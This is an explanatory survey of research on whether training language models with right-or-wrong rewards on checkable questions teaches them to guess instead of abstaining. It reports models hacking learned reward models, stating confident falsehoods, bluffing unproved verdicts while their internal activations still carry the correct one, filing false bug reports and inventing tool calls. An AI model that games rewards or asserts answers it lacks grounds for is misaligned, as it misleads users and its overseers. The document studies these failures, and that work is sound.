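# Bias toward determinate answers from training only on checkable questions

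## Training on questions that have an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on questions whose answers a computer can check. Each of these checkable questions has an answer key, which is either a stored reference answer or a test. A program compares the model's answer with the reference answer or runs it against the test, and the result becomes the reward that steers further training. Developers use RLVR mainly to make reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, describes RLVR as the dominant way to train for reasoning after a model's initial training on text.

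Many of the questions people ask these models have no answer key. A math problem may lack a number, a request may have two meanings, or informed people may disagree. A good reply might then be "I don't know", a request for the missing detail, an account of the disagreement, or an objection to the question itself. A model whose reasoning is trained only on checkable questions may learn to give one definite answer in these cases too. Forced closure means committing to one definite answer when the question or the evidence does not support one. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, by saying "I don't know" or what is missing.

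### One step of the training

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate a checkable question with the problem of finding the value of c for which the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 has a radius of 1. Completing the square gives (x − 5)² + (y + 3)² = 34 − c, so 34 − c must equal 1, and the answer key is 33.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for training on questions with an answer key in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero is the simplest example. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program then looks for the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box at the end, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise, including when the model abstains. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code on a set of test cases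 instead. DeepSeek added a second reward for laying out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, uses the same right-or-wrong reward with a constant in place of the 1.

The next step turns the 16 rewards into instructions for changing the model. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes an "advantage" for each answer:

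advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers give the correct value, 33, ignoring the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. A reply that the problem cannot be solved would get the same −0.58 as a wrong number. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87, so a correct answer is reinforced much more strongly when it is rarer. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

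The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. It caps the size of each change and adds a penalty for drifting far from an earlier copy of the model. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. When that advantage is positive, the algebra, the checking, the tone and the act of stating a final result therefore all become more probable together.

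R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps, with 32 questions in each. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Throughout training, its prompt described a conversation in which the user asks a question and the assistant solves it.

### Why laboratories want a key

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people like. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human preferences and use its scores as the reward. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit flaws in these reward models during long training, known as reward hacking, and because retraining them takes computing power. A rule that compares two numbers leaves a model much less to exploit. With such a rule, developers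 also don't need to collect human-written solutions. DeepSeek considered these solutions expensive and thought they limited the model, since people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that helped R1-Zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual look-up and games as suitable domains, and says the only possible failure is an incorrect solution that passes the check. That seems too generous, because rule-based checkers also reject correct answers in an unexpected form, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a review of more than 150 studies and system reports. Still, few other rewards remain as reliable over thousands of training steps.

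Requiring an answer key narrows the range of questions a model can be trained on. DeepSeek's reasoning data for R1, the full model that followed R1-Zero, consisted of about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The company left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Tang and colleagues call data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the reference answer, a definition that covers valid proofs as well as poems.

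### Making keys for open-ended work

Developers run short of useful checkable questions. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) examined 136,000 checkable questions that developers had already used to train a small model at length. The model still gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to only about a quarter of them, so only those remained useful for training it. The paper also observes that developers typically discard tasks with long or open-ended solutions, such as medical diagnostic reasoning.

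Their remedy is to turn such text into multiple-choice questions. For example, one textbook exercise asks the student to explain what happens when ammonia is added to copper sulfate solution. A language model hides one reaction step in the textbook's explanation and writes plausible but wrong alternatives to it. The model being trained then sees the incomplete explanation and picks the option that fills the gap. With only three options, the model could often find the answer by elimination, but with nine, more than 70% of the mathematics questions were neither too easy nor too hard to train on. This produced over 700,000 tasks, some from textbook questions in medicine and economics whose original answers were several paragraphs long.

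Lu and colleagues also tried leaving the gap open and having another model judge what the trainee wrote. The trainee then failed every time on over 83% of the mathematics problems, largely because it solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap as instructed. They report that models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning strongly tend to do this.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, convert creative writing and subjective questions into multiple-choice questions. They chose these tasks because demand for them is high, citing an OpenAI analysis in which writing made up roughly a quarter of all ChatGPT use and about 40% of work-related messages. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and asked the model which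 was better, counting the preferred response as correct. The instructions don't let the model call a tie or answer that it depends on the reader. A model trained this way scored on average 3.29 points higher on seven open-ended benchmarks than one trained with a reward model. In preliminary runs on the multiple-choice questions alone, though, the model's responses became very short, and the researchers had to mix in a small amount of reward-model training to restore their length.

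In both conversions, the model trains on a different question from the one the source posed. "Explain this reaction" becomes "which of these nine passages was here?", and "write a story" becomes "which story did the rater prefer?" The benchmark gains suggest that at least some of the skill transfers, but the converted question leaves out whatever was open in the original. Tang and colleagues avoid the conversion by rewarding reasoning that makes a long reference answer, such as a full proof, more probable. Their method works without a checker but still needs one reference answer.

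### What else goes into a model

RLVR is one of several training stages. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for R1's base model). Li and colleagues find that imitation of long reasoning traces, distillation, RLVR and reward modelling recur across the published training recipes of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3 and several other model families.

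In the imitation stage, or supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of them for R1. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning traces that an earlier version of the model had written, filtered to keep only those that reached the correct answer. DeepSeek then trained smaller models to imitate R1's outputs, a process called distillation. A distilled model can therefore pick up the habits of an RLVR-trained model without receiving a right-or-wrong reward itself, which makes it hard to tell which stage a habit came from.

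Preference training may counter this bias by rewarding requests for clarification. To build the reward model for R1's general helpfulness, DeepSeek had a language model compare pairs of responses. Its instructions said that when a request is ambiguous, asking for clarification is more helpful than answering on assumptions. The effect was limited because DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage, as longer exposure led to reward hacking. DeepSeek also dropped every pair on which the judge model found no clear difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, says that work on reasoning with verifiable rewards often skips preference tuning entirely.

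By 2026 many developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria that a judging model applies to each answer. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes eight answers per task and a commercial model, GPT-5.4 Mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on its importance. Specified failings subtract points, but the total cannot fall below zero. A rubric can reward admitting uncertainty or noticing that a document does not cover something, but only if its writer includes such a criterion. Li and colleagues warn that a model may end up learning one judge's preferences. They also describe a separate type of training data for teaching a model when to answer, refuse or abstain.

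### Questions without a usable key

Questions can lack a usable key for quite different reasons, and the reply worth having changes with the reason.

| Kind of question | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to this model | What did a certain village council spend on road repairs in 1911? The figure is in a ledger that was never part of the training text. | Says "I don't know" and suggests where to look |
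| Unknown to anyone | What did Socrates eat on the morning of his trial? | Says that no record survives |
| Missing a fact | A train leaves at noon and travels at 80 km/h. When does it arrive? | Says that the distance is missing |
| Ambiguous in intent | What is the quickest way to Cambridge? | Asks whether the user means England or Massachusetts, or answers for both |
| Resting on a false premise | In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Says that he won only one |
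| Contested | Should voting be compulsory? | Sets out the main positions and what divides them |
| Badly framed | Which scheduling program will stop our patients missing appointments? (The reminder letters arrive after the appointment date.) | Questions whether the software is the problem |

The village ledger is a special case because somebody could write an answer key for it. Under a right-or-wrong reward, an honest "I don't know" would then count as a failure, even though it is the best reply this model can give. The train question has one clear meaning but too little information to settle it, while the Cambridge request could mean either of two complete questions, and the person asking knows which one they meant. An ambiguous request is one kind of underspecified request, which means a request that lacks a detail the right response depends on. A contested question is one on which informed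 people disagree for reasons other than carelessness or error, so the model can't find a key by doing more research. The scheduling question may have a correct answer, because one program may be better than the other, but choosing the better program would not stop the clinic's patients from missing appointments. Problem formulation means deciding what the problem is, including its goal, scope and test of success, and somebody has already done this by the time a question enters a training set.

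A real question often belongs to several rows. "What is the best treatment for my back pain?" lacks facts about the patient, leaves "best" undefined, and raises issues that clinicians disagree about.

### The argument in five premises

The hypothesis that RLVR produces forced closure rests on a chain of claims:

1. The reward gives nothing for abstaining, for asking what the user meant or for offering several answers, so a guess with any chance of matching the key has the higher expected reward.
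2. Developers select the training questions to have one answer. They could write "cannot be determined" into a key, but the premise is that they rarely do.
3. Training therefore strengthens the act of committing to an answer, as well as the skill of finding the right one.
4. The habit carries over to questions without a usable key.
5. Nothing else in training offsets it.

If all five premises hold, a model trained this way will tend to give one definite answer to questions of every kind in the table. The premises need different kinds of evidence. Published recipes and datasets can mostly settle the first two. The third needs a comparison of the same model before and after RLVR, with the other stages held fixed. The fourth could be true of some kinds of question and false of others. For example, a model might learn to spot a missing distance and still pick a side on compulsory voting. The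 fifth is the most vulnerable, since a single stage that reliably teaches abstention would make it false for the questions that stage covers.

A model could show forced closure even if training on checkable questions did not cause it. Pretraining text contains many confident answers, and human raters may prefer decisive ones. A model trained on another model's reasoning traces picks up that model's manner, and a model will usually give a final answer in a box if the prompt demands one. Showing that a reasoning model answers unanswerable questions therefore doesn't establish why it does so.

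## Why the reward and the choice of questions favour a definite answer

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, giving that answer has an expected reward of p, while abstaining always earns 0. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument to explain why models state plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). They asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date is right about once in 365 attempts, so under a right-or-wrong reward a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

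Their general proof concerns a test-taker who hasn't seen the answer key but has beliefs about which keys are possible. An abstention scores 0 under every possible key, while at least one answer scores 1 under a key the test-taker thinks possible, so that answer has a higher expected score. The proof assumes that no key counts an abstention as correct.

The same reward is standard for short factual questions, according to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). Kalai and colleagues write that right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking for clarification or leaving out doubtful details.

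### How sure a model should be before it answers

An error penalty makes some guesses unprofitable. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That beats the 0 for abstaining only when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Error penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 | Expected score of answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
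| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstain when it loses 9. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, derives a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering under the common scheme in which a wrong answer loses one point.

The rule is much older than language models. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call L/(1 + L) Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. Adding L to all three scores and dividing by 1 + L gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and L/(1 + L) for an abstention. An error penalty of 3 is equivalent to giving three quarters of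 a point for "I don't know".

Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. A small penalty only removes the gain from blind guessing. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 0.2, which is the chance of picking the right option at random. A student who can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing.

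For language models, Kalai and colleagues propose prompts that state the penalty and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) This is stated-penalty, or open-rubric, evaluation. Without a stated penalty, they argue, no single model can be best, because higher penalties favour models that abstain more often. With a stated penalty, a model can adapt to each threshold, and an evaluator can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

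They want developers to add these instructions to the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when the best-known rankings still reward guessing. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper on abstention, Ravikumar (2026) reports that Kalai and co-authors renewed the call for rescoring in 2026. Ravikumar also reports a 2025 index that deducted one point per error, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored zero, matching or beating the other 33.

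A test whose instructions state a penalty for wrong answers can show whether a model is able to hold back from guessing, but not which stage of training made it guess when the instructions don't mention a penalty.

### A group of eight answers

Chow's rule describes what a rational test-taker would do, but reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to calculate expected scores. It compares the answers within a group, so whether it reinforces an abstention depends on the other answers in that group.

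In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) train models with groups of eight answers per question. They use a variant of DeepSeek's algorithm that skips the division by the standard deviation, so an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean. If two of the eight answers are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention, the mean reward is 0.25.

| Answers | Reward for each | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
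|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 1 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 5 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 1 abstention | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The abstention gets the same advantage as each wrong answer, −0.25. But the seven attempts have a total advantage of +0.25, because the two correct answers outweigh the five wrong ones. All seven involved the decision to attempt an answer, so this training step makes that decision more probable, even though most of the attempts were wrong.

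Bottman and Oblomkov derive a general formula for models that open each answer with one of two verdicts. Applied to attempting and abstaining, it gives

expected push toward attempting = (n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward of an attempt − average reward of an abstention)

where n is the number of answers in the group and h is the probability that the model attempts one. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the last bracket is simply the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the push can be zero but never points toward abstaining. It is strongest when the model attempts half the time and fades as h approaches 1. By then the model almost never writes an abstention, so a trainer who later decided to reward abstentions would find few to reward. The formula fits a reasoning model less exactly, since such a model may not settle on a verdict until the end of a long chain of reasoning.

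The model learns nothing from a question it always fails. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to abstain when a question is beyond their knowledge, notes that this holds even when some of the answers in the group are abstentions.

A right-or-wrong reward never directly reinforces guessing on questions the model always gets wrong. All of the direct pressure against abstaining comes from questions it sometimes gets right, where an attempt is often reasonable. If the model still guesses on hopeless questions after training, it has carried the habit over from the ones it sometimes got right.

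### Abstention before and after training

Gao and colleagues measured the effect by training two small models with a right-or-wrong reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short reference answers. For comparison, they prompted the original models to answer, or to abstain when uncertain.

| Model on Natural Questions | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
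| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Both models stopped abstaining. Llama's abstention rate fell to zero early in training, but its accuracy kept rising, enough that it also made fewer errors than before training. Qwen's rate of right answers rose by 14 points and its rate of wrong answers by 18.5, so the untrained model would score better if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 0.76 times the credit for a right one. *TruthRL* (2025), another paper on training models to abstain, also found that a right-or-wrong reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing.

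These results support the premise that training makes a model more likely to commit to an answer, at least for short factual questions. But abstention also fell to 0.0% when Gao and colleagues trained both models by supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, with no reward. Both methods used a training set in which every question has a definite answer, and in this experiment that was enough to remove abstention.

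Bottman and Oblomkov offer some evidence about what changes inside a model. Their main task is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. In some runs they rewarded the model for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, so it could safely bluff when the statement did not follow. When honesty collapsed, the model gave the correct verdict on at most 20% of the underivable statements. Yet on the easier version of the task, a simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before the training, could still identify which statements followed. Rewarding an unproved verdict differs from an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, but the result shows that a model can learn to give the rewarded verdict while its activations still carry the correct one.

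### Causes outside the reward

Confident errors also arise in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random plausible errors. To use the pretrained model as a classifier, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

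error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. Both subtracted terms are often small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and they argue that pretraining tends to keep δ small.

Birthdays are hard because no pattern links a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then be a poor model of the text. Some of a reasoning model's false answers therefore originate in pretraining, but the reward can explain why later training doesn't replace them with abstentions.

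Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers compare finished models. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains false statements.

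Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40. The second guesses, and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. The second model ranks higher on accuracy, with 64 points to 60. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, the second model would score 28 and the first would still score 60.

The survey shows that a developer who chooses between models by these scores will tend to choose the one that guesses. Whether training made the model guess is a separate question, so Ravikumar distinguishes between the reward during training, the selection of models by benchmark score, and decisions about the deployed product. A benchmark directly affects a model's parameters only if developers also train on its questions, as some do with the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K.

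Kalai and colleagues support their case with proofs and a survey. Vempala, who worked with them, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Incentives also don't fully determine the outcome. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company post about the paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. This is the developer's own claim, but it fits poorly with the idea that training for reasoning always produces more confident errors.

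### Questions that developers leave out or rewrite

The reward would do less to suppress doubt if doubt were the reference answer to many training questions. Developers can write such questions, as Bottman and Oblomkov did. In their task, "underivable" is sometimes the right verdict, and a model can prove it by listing everything that does follow from the facts and rules. When they rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof or list, the model kept judging 90% to 99.5% of underivable statements correctly throughout training. A strict right-or-wrong reward can preserve the answer "this does not follow" if the answer key contains it and the checker can confirm it.

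Two answers to the same question can differ in how easily an automated checker can verify them, and the answer that reports finding nothing wrong is often harder to verify. Bottman and Oblomkov give the example of a model that reviews a computer program. If the model reports a bug and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the report. But a finite set of tests generally can't prove that a program has no bugs, so training must either reward the answer "correct" without full proof or give it no reward.

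Questions with several defensible answers cause a different problem. A key with one reference answer marks the others wrong, so a developer has good reason to treat such a question as faulty and remove it. If it stays in, training pushes the model toward the reference answer. Suppose a model answers "Should voting be compulsory?" eight times, with four for and four against, and the reference answer is yes. Each yes gets an advantage of +0.5 and each no gets −0.5, and both move the model toward always answering yes. With a right-or-wrong reward, the total push is largest when the answers are evenly split, so a model whose answers reflect a real division of opinion gets the strongest correction.

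Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found mistakes in 6.49% of the questions overall and in 57% of those on virology. On a faulty question, a model that reproduces the key's mistake gets full marks, while a model that declines to choose gets 0, the same as one that picks an option the key marks wrong.

Developers can also keep an open question in the training set by converting it to multiple choice, as Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. The model can then earn reward by guessing. A random choice among nine passages is right one time in nine, and a random choice between two stories matches the rater's preference half the time.

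A policy question shows what else may go missing. An economics textbook might ask, "Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre at busy times?" and discuss the matter over two pages. A developer could turn this into a checkable question: "Which measure would most efficiently reduce traffic in a city centre? (a) a charge at busy times, (b) wider roads, (c) cheaper parking, (d) an advertising campaign." The key is (a), and many economists would agree. Several parts of the original question have disappeared:

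- The word "should". The new question takes less traffic as the goal and efficiency as the standard, so the model no longer has to weigh either against anything else.
- The people who pay. A night cleaner with no bus home may lose from a charge that benefits the city on average.
- Facts about the city, such as whether its trains have room for more passengers and what the council would do with the money.
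- Any proposal outside the four options, including a trial period or a charge with exemptions.
- The disagreement. Two people can accept the same traffic forecast and still disagree about the charge, and no option lets the model say why.
- The strength of the case. The model earns one point for (a) whether the evidence is overwhelming or barely tips the balance.

A model can learn some useful economics from the rewritten question. It gets no practice in deciding what the city ought to care about.

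### From trained questions to untrained ones

The reward is calculated only for training questions, so none of this determines how a model will behave on a question unlike any of them. A model could learn to guess whenever a question looks like an exam and still admit ignorance in ordinary conversation, as many students do. That model could earn the same reward during training as one that guesses everywhere.

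What happens on other questions depends on the parameters they share with the training questions. Bottman and Oblomkov give a first-order approximation for one training step:

change in the log-odds of attempting question j = η × Σᵢ Pᵢ × ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

Here η is the step size and Pᵢ is the push toward attempting that comes from training question i. The last term is the inner product of two gradients, gᵢ and gⱼ, which are the directions in parameter space that most increase attempting on questions i and j. If the two directions largely agree, training on question i makes the model more likely to attempt question j. If they are unrelated, training on i has almost no effect on j, and if they oppose each other, it makes the model less likely to attempt j. We cannot work out the sign or size of this term from a general argument about incentives when question j involves a missing distance, an ambiguous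 request or a moral dispute.

Che and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which every question has its own parameter for answering or abstaining, so training on one question can't affect another. Real models share most of their parameters across questions, so training on some questions can change how they respond to others, sometimes a lot. When Bottman and Oblomkov gave two code-reviewing models a very large reward for finding real bugs, the models also began to report bugs in programs that had none. The models judged only 45% and 52% of the correct programs to be correct, although false bug reports were never rewarded.

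Gao and colleagues' results show that the loss of abstention carries over to some new questions. They trained their models only on Natural Questions, but abstention also fell to 0.0% on three other sets, covering general knowledge, biomedicine and school science. Qwen2.5-7B had previously abstained on 21.8% of the biomedical questions. All three sets still have answer keys, so the experiment shows the loss carrying over from one set of checkable questions to another.

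Ravikumar describes a 2026 study in which Yin and colleagues tested whether models would invent a tool call when they had no tool, or only an irrelevant one, and should have declined. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which contains no tools, made invented calls more frequent. Ravikumar attributes this to a learned policy of always producing a number, but that explanation fits mathematics better than it fits calls to missing tools. Models also invented more calls when a prompt switched them into reasoning, with no further training, so some of the effect may come from reasoning at length rather than from the reward.

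## Answering questions that cannot be answered

Gao and colleagues' models stopped abstaining, but the questions all had answers. To test the fourth premise, that this habit carries over to questions without a usable answer key, researchers use questions that can't be answered as written. Any definite answer to such a question is wrong, so a model can't make up for wrong guesses with correct ones.

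Researchers score these tests with two measures. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Suppose 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 30 questions, 24 of them unanswerable. Its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. A program that abstained every time would have 100% recall but only 40% precision, so high recall means little unless precision is also checked.

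### Four small models before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward and compared how often each abstained before and after training. Two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), and two had already learned to follow instructions (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions.

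The researchers had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, make problems from the same collection unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. It could also leave a problem alone if every change would look silly. The researchers call the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

In one original problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from the numbers 1 to 69. The spoiled version doesn't say that the numbers start at 1, so they could also run from 18 to 52 with 21 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model with the standard training assumed, with no basis in the problem, that there were 18 numbers, and answered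 37.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes a general explanation for why models fail to abstain, which is that they misread the user's question and give an answer that would be right for the misread version. When a fact is missing, the model makes it up, and when a premise is false, the model may treat it as true.

Shi and colleagues tested models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 246 SUM problems that people had checked, 600 math word problems from UMWP, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. Every question came with an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote this for 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues report that abstention rates fell substantially for all four models on all three sets, with eleven of the twelve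 rates ending below 10%.

The training questions were all mathematical, yet abstention also fell on SelfAware. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, at least for questions to which nobody knows the answer. The drop could only be small, though, because before training the models had abstained on at most about a fifth of the questions, averaged over the three sets.

The set-up may also exaggerate the effect. The scoring accepted only the exact phrase in the box, so a reply that explained what was missing and then gave a provisional number counted as a failure. If the training prompts carried the same instruction, as the paper's description suggests, the models were trained on about 40,000 questions where giving that phrase earned no reward. They may have learned to ignore this instruction, which most users never give.

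### Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by SUM problems. For these, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training, then the result with the SUM problems. The last column gives the average accuracy on five sets of answerable problems, mostly in mathematics.

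| Model | Abstained, UMWP | Abstained, SelfAware | Abstained, SUM | Mean accuracy, answerable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

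The three larger models went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on most unanswerable questions. The two runs used the same reinforcement learning and all-or-nothing reward, and differed only in their questions and answer keys. So the loss of abstention in the standard run came largely from a training set in which "I don't know" was never the right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov likewise found that a model keeps judging statements underivable if that is sometimes the correct answer in the key.

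Accuracy on the answerable sets fell by 2 to 4 points on average. The largest fall was 10 points, for the 1.5B model on a competition set of only 40 problems. Llama lost 4 points on GSM8K and gained 2 on Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems.

It is less clear how well these models distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones outside mathematics. The study used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware and included no answerable factual questions for comparison. A model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%, but the study did not test whether it would still answer a simple factual question, such as what the capital of France is.

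The 1.5B model hardly changed on the mathematical sets. When Shi and colleagues tried other proportions of unanswerable problems, its average abstention rate stayed around 15% with 1% or 10% but reached 90% with 30%. One likely reason for the small change is that the model abstained too rarely for the reward to reinforce abstaining. Both instruction-tuned models, by contrast, often learned to abstain within the first 50 training steps.

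Accuracy fell more when a larger proportion of the problems were unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, accuracy on the answerable sets fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%.

Some of the "unanswerable" training problems were probably faulty. When two of the researchers checked 300 random samples, they judged 86.93% of o3-mini's changes to be correct, against 66.78% for GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. If o3-mini's rate holds for the whole set, about 13% of the added problems were defective. Where such a problem could still be solved, the training rewarded the model for giving up on it. The two researchers, who know competition mathematics, often disagreed at first about whether a problem had been spoiled. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance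 and 1 is perfect.

### Six reasons to abstain

Mathematics problems with a deleted fact are a narrow sample of unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts. It covers six reasons for abstaining: the answer is unknown, the question has a false premise, a fact is missing ("underspecified context"), the request is ambiguous ("underspecified intent"), the answer depends on a person's views or experience, or the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended. In one example of a missing fact, a dog's owner gives the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

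AbstentionBench counts many more kinds of replies as abstentions than Shi and colleagues did. A model can abstain by expressing doubt, asking for the missing fact, correcting the premise or giving a partial answer with a caveat. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, decides whether each reply qualifies, and it agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. Its instructions include the label showing whether abstention was appropriate, which could bias its decisions toward that label.

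Each dataset mixes unanswerable questions with answerable ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have a precision of 44.7%. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested rarely abstained on answerable questions. Their precision was close to 100% on most datasets, and they differed mainly in recall.

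Recall varied widely with the kind of question. Models almost always abstained on BIG-Bench's "known unknowns", which include future events and unsolved problems, but almost never on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1's average recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

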